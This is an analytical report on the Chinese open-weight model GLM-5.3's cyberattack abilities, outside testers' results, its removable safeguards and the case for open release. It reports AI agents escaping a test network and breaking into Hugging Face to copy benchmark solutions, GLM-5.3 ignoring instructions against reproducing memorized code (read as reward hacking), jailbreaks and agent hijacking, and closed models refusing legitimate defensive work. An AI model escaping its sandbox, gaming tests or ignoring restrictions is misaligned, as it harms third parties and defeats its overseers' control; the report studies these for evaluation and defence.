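The figures for the closed models seem to come from their makers, who used somewhat different methods. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company ran ExploitGym on a faster service than its public one and then rescaled the times. Some of the rescaled attempts exceed the official time limits, which may slightly raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI also ran ExploitBench five times per task, while Z.ai ran it three times. If OpenAI pooled the capabilities in the same way as Z.ai, its model had more chances to show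 each one.

Z.ai's choice of Claude Code, however, may have helped GLM-5.3. GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 13 flaws when Lee and Brumley ran it in their plain testing program, and on 20 when they ran it in OpenAI's own programming tool. None of these differences is likely to reverse the order on ExploitBench or ExploitGym, where the closed models are well ahead, but they are a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points.

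Training data could matter more. The flaws in all three tests are public, and Z.ai trained the model on security material that it has not described. Z.ai removed the projects' version histories from the CyberGym tasks and restricted web access, which stops a model from looking up a repair during the test. Neither measure helps if the model saw the repair in training. The tests are also not fully independent, because more than half of ExploitGym consists of ordinary programs whose flaws come mainly from CyberGym.

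Lambert considered whether Z.ai had trained too narrowly for benchmarks. The company has a motive to do so, since its share price responds to well-known rankings, and Lambert thinks it probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do. On launch day, before the weights were out, Lambert still concluded that the scores were real, but that GLM-5.3 was likely narrower than its American rivals.

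Another problem is that CyberGym measures something easier than what most people mean by finding vulnerabilities. It points the model towards a flaw that is known to exist, whereas in real work nobody knows where the flaw is, or whether there is one. noze reports that when the CyberGym researchers let agents search freely, the agents caused 759 crashes in 60 projects, 35 of which still occurred in the latest versions. After people examined these by hand, nine distinct, previously unknown flaws remained, or one for every 84 of the original crashes.

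That search used much older models, and GLM-5.3 may waste less of people's time. Z.ai's list of 2,436 vulnerabilities, which it found with its security partners, is more direct evidence that GLM-5.3 can discover vulnerabilities than the model's CyberGym score is.

### Was the ability "emergent"?

Z.ai used the word "emergent" in the title of its launch post, "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", and on the model card. In machine learning, the word usually describes an ability that appears as a model grows or trains for longer, even though nobody aimed for it.

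The word is misleading when applied to finding flaws, because Z.ai trained the model to find them. Training ordinarily improves the abilities that a developer rewards.

Z.ai has a better case on building exploits. According to DeepLearning.AI, the company meant to improve the discovery of flaws and did not intend to more than double the model's ExploitBench score. But DeepLearning.AI also attributes the improvement to the model pursuing "available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities". If the environments did reward exploitation, Z.ai trained for that too, and only the size of the effect was a surprise. Z.ai could settle this by stating whether any of its training tasks gave credit for a working exploit.

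Other results in the model card give some support to the idea that the skill carried over from programming. GLM-5.3 improved just as sharply on long tasks that aren't specific to security. It scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, against GLM-5.2's 4.6%. On SWE-Marathon, which tests long programming projects, it scored 42.5% against 19.4%. Building an exploit requires many of the same habits, such as testing a guess, reading the error and trying something else. Wang and colleagues also say that exploitation is hard partly because it requires sustained progress over a long task. A model that improved at long technical work in general would therefore probably improve at exploitation too.

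It is harder to explain why the growth was such a surprise. Wang and colleagues counted 4 successes for GLM-5.1 on ExploitGym, under a two-hour limit. Z.ai's own table lists 29 for GLM-5.2 and 105 for GLM-5.3. The test conditions differed and 4 is a very small number, so the first increase may not have been sevenfold. Still, anyone who had seen it had reason to expect another large increase. Perhaps Z.ai had not seen it, since ExploitGym appeared only in May and the company may not have run GLM-5.2 on it until it was preparing the August launch.

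A company that mainly watched CyberGym would have had less warning, because the gains in its scores shrank near the top of the scale just as the ability to build attacks was rising quickly. noze lists leaderboard scores of 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, and Z.ai's later figures are 77.2% and 84.5%.

The cause of the improvement matters to other developers. If it came from the security tasks, a company could train a good programming model without the hacking ability by leaving those tasks out. Leaving them out would not help much if the improvement came from long technical work in general, and any developer training a model on such work should then expect it to become better at attacks. Z.ai could test this by repeating part of the training without the security tasks and comparing the exploit scores. It has not published such an experiment, and its published figures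 are compatible with a mixture of the two causes.

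## What did outside testers find once the weights were public?

The GLM-5.3 scores in the previous section all come from Z.ai, which chose the tests, the settings and the comparison models. Once the weights were on Hugging Face, anyone with enough hardware could check those scores. At least four organisations published cybersecurity results over the next nine weeks: CAISI on September 17, Anthropic on September 29, the security research firm Irregular in late October, and Japan's AI Safety Institute on October 30.

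### Where open-weight models stood in July

The American and British governments had tested the previous open-weight models weeks before, which provides a fairly good baseline. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2 came closer to Opus 4.8 on CAISI's collection of hard security puzzles, solving 39.3% to Opus 4.8's 48.4%, but GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

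CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores on science and mathematics tests to make sure its setup wasn't lowering the model's performance. It ran the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The figures therefore compare the models' abilities, which may exceed what a member of the public could get from them.

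Two weeks later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 was almost three points higher than it had been two weeks earlier, although the model was the same, so small differences between published scores probably mean little. The larger difference was at the top of the scale, where the best closed models ran code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 did so on none.

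The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The network has no active defenders, the attacker is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI therefore take a completed run as evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

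UK AISI used results like these to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It found the closed model that performed about as well as a given open-weight model and counted the months between their releases. The institute's paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 short tasks, which puts it four months behind. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

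UK AISI considered the seven-month figure the weaker of the two because it had only a few simulated networks to test on. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled partway through lacked the security skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, before those jumps. The estimate came with a further warning that GLM-5.2's results did not show whether an open-weight model would soon make a similar jump.

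### Building a working attack

In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity. It estimated that the model was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting back from August, that puts GLM-5.3 roughly level with the leading American systems of April, when the big jumps occurred.

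CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 out of 16 (about 61%) on ExploitBench, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. That was nearly double Kimi K3's score from eight weeks earlier and slightly higher than CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview. CAISI kept the best of GLM-5.3's three attempts at each task, and the lead of a few points over Mythos Preview is too small to rank the two models. But GLM-5.3 was clearly in Mythos Preview's range, unlike GLM-5.2.

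Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, ran the same benchmark with one attempt per task. On October 2 it had published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Claude models and concluded that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then GLM-5.3 had been out for five weeks, and there were already reports that it was much better at attacks, so the institute tested it too.

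In the first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 2.80. The institute then read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades an attempt. It may have written working attacks on some of those tasks but earned no points for them because it never submitted them.

The fault was probably in how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before it acts. The institute changed three settings at once, so that the software explicitly requested reasoning, kept the reasoning it received, and sent it back to the model at later steps. With these changes, GLM-5.3 called the grading tool 181 times instead of 19 and scored 8.34 points, or 52.1%. GLM-5.2 rose only to 3.37 points, or 21.0%. The institute could not determine how much each change had contributed.

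Two runs of the same weights differed nearly fourteenfold, which is a good reason to distrust low scores. A model that fails to complete an attack may still be able to do so with different settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute drew a similar lesson for open-weight models in particular, since attackers can change the tools, the information and the number of tries as they like.

The Japanese test also shows how many of the 41 flaws GLM-5.3 turned into complete attacks, a figure Z.ai had not published. The model ran code of its choice on seven. On an eighth, it gained control over which instruction the program would carry out next, which the benchmark also places in its top level. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. GLM-5.3 reached at least the middle level on 31 flaws, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2.

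A score of 52% corresponds to fully completing about a sixth of the tasks. The leading closed models had fully completed about half in July, although they may have had more attempts at each task.

The comparison is probably a little unfair to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Its score of 5.22 points, or 32.6%, comes from the institute's earlier round of testing, and the institute reran only the two GLM models with the new settings. CAISI had measured 38.1% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 still scores well above both figures.

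GLM-5.3 spent a total of about 74 hours on the 41 tasks, at an estimated cost of $679, or less than $17 per task. It ran code of its choice in seven cases, which works out to about $97 per case, including the cost of the failures. These figures cover renting the model but not the work of setting up the test.

The institute attached three cautions to its results. First, the test runs the JavaScript engine by itself, while a real browser has further defences around it, so taking over the engine would not by itself give an attacker control of the browser or the whole computer. Second, the flaws were already public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them or finished exploits. Third, the grader confirms what an attack achieved but not which flaw it used, so a successful attack may have used a different flaw from the one named in the task.

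Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for "Mythos", which probably means Mythos Preview. The article does not give the number of attempts. Each model would need roughly 2,300 independent attempts for a gap of two percentage points to equal two standard errors. With a few hundred each, the models could be equally good, or GLM-5.3 could even be slightly better.

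Anthropic has an interest in this result. It had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because, Fasano and colleagues explain, it expected the same ability to spread to other models. The finding that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview supports that decision and makes a competitor's product look dangerous, especially since the researchers also found its safeguards easy to bypass. But a company rarely gains by announcing that a free model is almost as good as one of its own. CAISI doesn't sell models, and its estimate points to the same month. The choice of comparison still matters, because Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by late September, and Mythos 5 is far ahead of GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own table.

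### Attacks with many stages

An exploit is usually one part of a real break-in. The intruder also has to find a way through the network, reach the machines that matter and get the data out, and each stage depends on the one before. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests models on these multi-stage attacks, using scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model has to choose a route, carry out the steps in the right order and recover when an approach fails.

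Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular tested the weights as Z.ai had released them, without further training. In the scenarios it completed, the model moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do so well before.

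"At least once" is a generous standard, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The figure shows that GLM-5.3 can sometimes finish such an attack, but not that an attacker could count on it. An occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts, but a real target might notice the failures, which a simulation may not penalise.

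OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, AsiaOne reports. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the exact ratio means little. But chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide, and a difference in difficulty could explain it only if GPT-6 Astra's scenarios were much easier. GLM-5.3 seems to be further behind on long attacks than on single exploits, as GLM-5.2 was when UK AISI tested it.

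### Answers from memory

Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 arrived at its answers. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code, asked the model to find them, and then reviewed records of successful runs with the help of an AI agent. In roughly 80% of the runs they reviewed, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, which raises doubts about this kind of security test.

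This is possible because developers train language models on huge amounts of public code, and a model can reproduce some of it almost word for word. A model that has memorized the original version of a file can detect a planted flaw as a change from that version, without necessarily identifying why the altered code is dangerous.

Pogorelec writes that recalled code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached, so the model might still have succeeded without its memory in some of the 80% of runs where recall played a part. Suppose a model finds half of the planted flaws in such a test, and the runs that Irregular examined are typical. In code it had never seen, the model would find only 10% of flaws if recall was essential every time it played a part, and 50% if recall was never essential. The true figure is presumably somewhere in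 between.

Memorized code is also less useful for finding the flaws that matter most in practice. When a flaw has gone unnoticed in a program for years, the version the model memorized contains it too, so comparing the two doesn't reveal it. A test with planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model would find old, undiscovered ones. It may be a better guide to how well the model would find flaws recently introduced into familiar code.

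The same doubt applies to the benchmarks that Z.ai used. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 may have memorized the repaired code, and Irregular's researchers point out that cutting off internet access does not prevent this. ExploitBench is less exposed to this problem because it gives every model the repair at the start, but having memorized a published exploit could still help a model, as the Japanese institute warned.

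Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing, so recall probably inflates everyone's scores, though it is harder to tell whether it inflates them equally. The ordinary programming results in CAISI's July report are some evidence that public benchmarks overstate the ability of Z.ai's models more than Anthropic's. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished test, whose answers no model could have memorised. However, this was a different model and a different skill, and the private test may simply suit the Claude models better.

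The planted-flaw tests had not prohibited using recalled code. The researchers then ran separate tests in which they explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced code verbatim anyway and used it to reach the correct answer.

Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, a kind of cheating that a model can learn in training when a faulty grader rewards it. GLM-5.3 may instead just be poor at following instructions about what not to write, which would be less worrying. In either case, a tester who marks only the final answer will record a success and miss the violation, and a developer who rewards such answers in training may teach the model to ignore instructions more often. Pogorelec quotes Irregular's advice to test how reliably the model respects restrictions before giving it "broader access or autonomy".

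### How the results compare with Z.ai's

ExploitBench allows the most direct check on Z.ai's figures, since three organisations ran it on both GLM models.

| Tester | Attempts per task for GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Three, counting anything achieved in any of them | 24.4% | 54.4% | Not in its table |
| CAISI | Three, counting the best | 21.4%, later 24% | About 61% | 38.1% |
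| Japan's AI Safety Institute | One | 21.0% | 52.1% | 32.6% |

All three testers' results support Z.ai's main claim about exploits, with GLM-5.3 scoring more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. If anything, Z.ai understated the model's ability. CAISI reported a higher score than Z.ai did, using a counting rule that was no more generous, and the Japanese institute came within about two points of Z.ai's score with a single attempt at each task. The settings may explain this, since the Japanese institute found that they greatly affected scores.

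The hardening during the two-week review seems to have left the model's skill at building exploits intact, though it may have changed how readily the model helps with an attack. Z.ai almost certainly measured its 54.4% before the review ended, while the outside testers worked after the release and got scores that were about the same or higher. If Z.ai had removed much of the model's ability to build exploits, the later scores should have been clearly lower.

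The outside results neither confirm nor contradict Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 slightly beats the best American models on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws. CAISI's ExploitBench score, Anthropic's attack rate and Irregular's network scenarios all measure attacks instead. The memory problem is a reason to give the claim less weight. Z.ai's model card doesn't cover whether GLM-5.3 follows instructions during security work, the area Irregular criticised most.

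Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models range from about four months to about seven. CAISI estimates around four months, and Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview implies about the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

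The estimates may disagree less than they seem to. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview arrived. Six or seven months before August is January or February, when models like Opus 4.6 were the best available. Closed models improved abruptly between those dates. If GLM-5.3 is slightly below Mythos Preview, one method might match it with April's models and another with the last models it clearly equals. A small difference in score can then change the estimated lag by two months or more.

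How far GLM-5.3 trails closed models also depends on the kind of task. Irregular noted that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is only at the start of that progression, it is about eight months behind on multi-stage attacks. That would be consistent with UK AISI's July results, in which GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated network than on short tasks.

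Even the longer estimates settle the question that UK AISI had left open in July. GLM-5.2 completed no attacks at the top level of ExploitBench in the Japanese tests, and neither did Kimi K3 in the American and British tests. GLM-5.3 completed several, and anyone could download its weights about four months after Anthropic had judged a model with similar skills too risky for general release.

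## What could two weeks of hardening do for a model that anyone can download?

The attack skills that outside testers measured in GLM-5.3 would be less worrying if the model reliably refused to use them for criminals. Z.ai said it would spend part of the two-week delay hardening the model's protections against misuse. But most of those protections run on Z.ai's servers, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the rest.

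### What survives the download

Z.ai described three protections at the launch. A classifier, typically a smaller model that sorts text into categories, screens requests to GLM-5.3. A second system monitors the model's reasoning as it works. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks.

A classifier can use only the information in a request, and a request to test a server for weaknesses looks much the same whether or not the sender owns the server. Monitoring the model's reasoning may partly make up for this, since it can show where a long series of steps is heading. Lambert cautions that how well these systems work depends heavily on the details, and that it is unclear how well any AI company implements them.

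The classifier and the monitor don't come with the weights, so a company that hosts GLM-5.3 for customers has to build its own if it wants them. Z.ai could have made this easier by publishing its classifier too, as Meta has done with its Llama Guard filters. The model card explains how to run GLM-5.3 locally but does not mention a filter. An attacker with a private copy would leave one out. But few people own hardware that can run a model this large, so many will use it through a host, where a filter would work.

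The trusted-access scheme also depends on Z.ai's servers, because someone running a private copy has no account for Z.ai to check. DeepLearning.AI therefore calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary, in contrast to the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software.

The trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the download, and a new owner can train them away. This is much easier than teaching a model to hack, because the model already has the skill and retraining only has to make it more likely to use it. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Z.ai had conceded at the launch that it could not control what people did with the public weights.

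Hardening can last when the person running the model wants to keep it. One example is resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work against its own user. CAISI tried publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI developed new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. Honest users have no reason to train this resistance away, so if Z.ai improved it during the two weeks, most copies of GLM-5.3 will keep the improvement. It does nothing, however, to stop an attacker from using the model.

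### How well the trained refusals held

CAISI ran the GLM-5.2 weights on its own servers, without Z.ai's screening or monitoring, so its tests show how the trained refusals perform by themselves. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals. But it did not refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks.

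These two results are compatible. Engineers who protect browsers also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and nothing in an ExploitBench task suggests criminal intent. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai said GLM-5.3's safeguards would reject malicious requests while supporting legitimate defensive testing. But the model cannot check who is asking, so any rule it follows will help some attackers or turn away some defenders.

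Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a stricter model, refused so consistently that the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive tasks. It would have given an attacker more help than Opus 4.7, but it also gave more help to SaferAI, a legitimate tester.

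Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its attack scenarios.

Even at the lower end of Anthropic's range, the safeguards would do little to stop someone who kept trying. If each attempt has a 64% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding within two attempts and a 95% chance within three. A company hosting the model might notice the failed attempts and could close the account, but nobody else sees the attempts made on a private copy.

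Anthropic has an interest in this result too, but the CAISI and SaferAI results for GLM-5.2 also show gaps in Z.ai's safeguards.

Anthropic's protections for Claude include systems outside the model, such as the one that redirects some requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only its trained refusals. CAISI's July comparison had the same imbalance, since it tested the American models as the public could use them, with any outer filters the developers had set up. This is a fair way to compare what an attacker can get from each model. But it doesn't show that Z.ai is worse than Anthropic at training a model to refuse, because a copy of Claude without its outer systems might also comply with harmful requests.

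The hardening's effect is hard to judge because these testers used different tests on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 refused no exploit-building tasks in July, and Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 after its release. So there is no sign that Z.ai made the model more reluctant to build attacks when the request doesn't mention a criminal purpose, though it may have made the model more likely to refuse openly malicious requests.

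### Testing for the worst case

Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, so for the review to be useful, reviewers have to assume that someone will. They can then measure how much harm the model could do without refusals.

OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a capable attacker by retraining gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

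The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that did not reach the level the company classes as "High" capability in either field. It did not substantially exceed what other open-weight models could already do, though it may have added slightly to the risk in biology. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release gpt-oss.

GLM-5.3 would probably fail the comparison with other open-weight models, even without hostile retraining. Its ExploitBench score in CAISI's tests was nearly double that of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The result of a test like the comparison with o3 would depend on how much capability Z.ai considers too much to release, which the company has not published.

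Hostile retraining might add less to GLM-5.3 than to a general-purpose model. Z.ai had already trained it to find flaws, and the released version builds exploits when asked, so its ordinary benchmark scores may be fairly close to the worst case. Those scores are still a minimum, because an attacker could train the model further on one kind of target. CAISI made a similar point about its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, which measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

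Two weeks is enough time for a fair amount of testing. CAISI finished its whole assessment of GLM-5.2, which also covered biology, mathematics and programming, 22 days after the weights came out. Japan's AI Safety Institute needed about 74 hours of running time to test GLM-5.3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. Z.ai also had the equipment and staff for a short round of hostile retraining. But if the results had been bad, Z.ai would have had little time to do anything except postpone the release.

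### Taking the skill out of the model

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections added after the base model was built. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

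Filtering lasts longer than trained refusals because an attacker has to teach the model the missing information instead of just removing its refusals. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker who gives it a search tool may get around much of the protection.

The method is a poor fit for GLM-5.3. Z.ai would have needed to train a new base model, which it could not have done in two weeks. Knowledge of how to build exploits is also much harder to separate from the rest of the training data than knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A language model can be good at most things without knowing about pathogens in detail, but building exploits draws on ordinary programming knowledge, including how programs use memory and why they crash. A model that had never read about memory errors would be worse at preventing them, and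 Z.ai sells GLM-5.3 mainly to programmers.

GLM-5.3 also learned much of its skill through practice, which filtering text would not prevent. The nearest equivalent to a filter would be to leave the security tasks out of post-training. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so repeating much of that training would probably have taken longer than the review. Retraining might not have removed the skill either, if part of it came from practice at long programming tasks. Someone with enough computing power could also add the security practice back.

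Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that resist retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that simulates hostile retraining while the model is being trained and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined this kind of defence and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat it. Even a method that worked would be awkward for Z.ai, because such methods try to keep a model bad at a subject however anyone retrains it, and Z.ai wants defenders to be able to use the skill.

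Warning defenders suits a model like GLM-5.3 better. Before releasing the weights, a developer can use the model to search important software for flaws and report them to the maintainers. Once the maintainers fix a flaw and users install the update, it stays fixed, whatever anyone later does to the weights. Z.ai did some of this. It published its list of flaws on launch day and, according to Axios, offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers with a GLM model.

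The remaining option is to withhold the weights and offer GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's own service, where the classifier, the monitor and the account checks all work. This is the only option that reliably keeps attackers from getting a private copy, unless someone steals the weights. But Z.ai would have lost the foreign customers who will not send their data to a Chinese company. It had also already promised, in a launch post that Lambert quotes, to release the full weights once the "necessary safety evaluations and release preparations" were complete.

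### Does any of this matter once the weights are out?

Lambert argued on launch day that "this type of safety barely matters when true open-weights are coming." If Z.ai did not release such a model, another company would. Models with these skills are also getting smaller, which makes them easier to run and modify, perhaps without safeguards. In Lambert's view, the least careful developer determines how far the skills spread. Lambert credited Z.ai with doing some of the right things but wanted governments or industry coalitions to lead an effort to prepare all software for the change.

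An article on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the article, governments should expect everyone to be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should therefore put less effort into requiring guardrails and more into improving the security of public and private systems.

The evidence on GLM-5.3 mostly supports Lambert on trained refusals. They failed often even before anyone retrained the model, and Z.ai's other protections did not come with the weights. The refusals may still deter careless or casual users, but someone planning a serious attack would have little trouble getting past them.

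Lambert's point that another company would release a similar model is less convincing as an argument against delay. Other developers will probably catch up, but it matters when. At its release, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of the open-weight models CAISI had tested before it. If the next comparable model was three months away, withholding GLM-5.3 would have given defenders three more months before attackers could download anything as good.

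Z.ai's delay gave defenders two weeks. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. Two weeks adds only about 7% to 12% to that lag, and the value of the extra time depends on how many important flaws people repaired in it. But Lambert's objection doesn't apply to this benefit, because it doesn't depend on safeguards that an attacker can remove.

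The delay may matter more as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner, the Concordia AI researcher who believed it was a first for a Chinese developer, saw it as a sign that China's management of open-weight risks was "becoming more sophisticated", according to ChinaTechNews.com. If other developers come to expect a safety review before releasing a model that is good at hacking, a company that skips one will have to explain why. This would also address Lambert's worry about the least careful developer, a problem no company can solve just by being careful itself.

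The precedent could also set a low standard. Other companies could copy the two-week wait without testing for the worst case or deciding in advance what result would stop a release. They would then get credit for caution while releasing the same weights slightly later. Z.ai's own practice was not yet consistent, since it released GLM-5.3-Flash during the larger model's review without announcing a separate review for it.

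Lambert returned to the subject on October 6, after Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models.

This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, since a wave of major attacks would have been hard to miss. But the weights had been public for less than six weeks. Z.ai has no record of what people do with private copies, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, or whether they used one. A modest rise in successful break-ins could easily have gone unnoticed.

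Lambert and the Lawfare article both call for society to prepare for attackers who have such models, and a good review could help with that even if the safeguards do not last. Software companies and governments need to know what a model can do before its weights are public. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 20 days after the release. If Z.ai had given CAISI or a similar body access when the review began on August 14, and the work had taken as long as it did for GLM-5.2, the results would have been ready about a week after the weights came out. A delay of just over three weeks would have let defenders see the results before the release.

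## Does the release help defenders or attackers more?

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. In the short run, GLM-5.3 probably helps attackers more, because they can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while defenders have to write a fix and get users to install it. But defenders also have a serious case for open weights, and their best example is a break-in a month before the launch.

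### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the site that would later host the GLM-5.3 weights. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could attack software. It had weakened both models' refusals and left out its usual filters to measure the most they could do.

The test was ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark that also appears in Z.ai's table. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions.

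Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that people upload. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents uploaded a dataset that ran their commands on a processing machine. They took over the machine, collected credentials for other systems and spread into several internal clusters. They eventually reached the production database and copied the test solutions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, including 7,677 on July 11. The agents also used leaked credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

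An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped catch the intrusion. To work out what the agents had done, the company first tried commercial models, which DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. With its help, the company reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or credentials left the company's servers.

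This is the clearest known case of a defender needing a model that no outside provider could block. It is weaker evidence for releasing GLM-5.3 in particular, because GLM-5.2 was already public and worked well enough. The task was reading attack logs, which takes much less offensive skill than building an exploit.

OpenAI offered another remedy by adding Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which lets verified defenders do more with its models. The programme helps only defenders who join before an attack, and Hugging Face advised others to have a model of their own tested and ready. Hugging Face has an interest in giving that advice because its business depends on people sharing open models, but it also said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

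### What GLM-5.3 offers defenders

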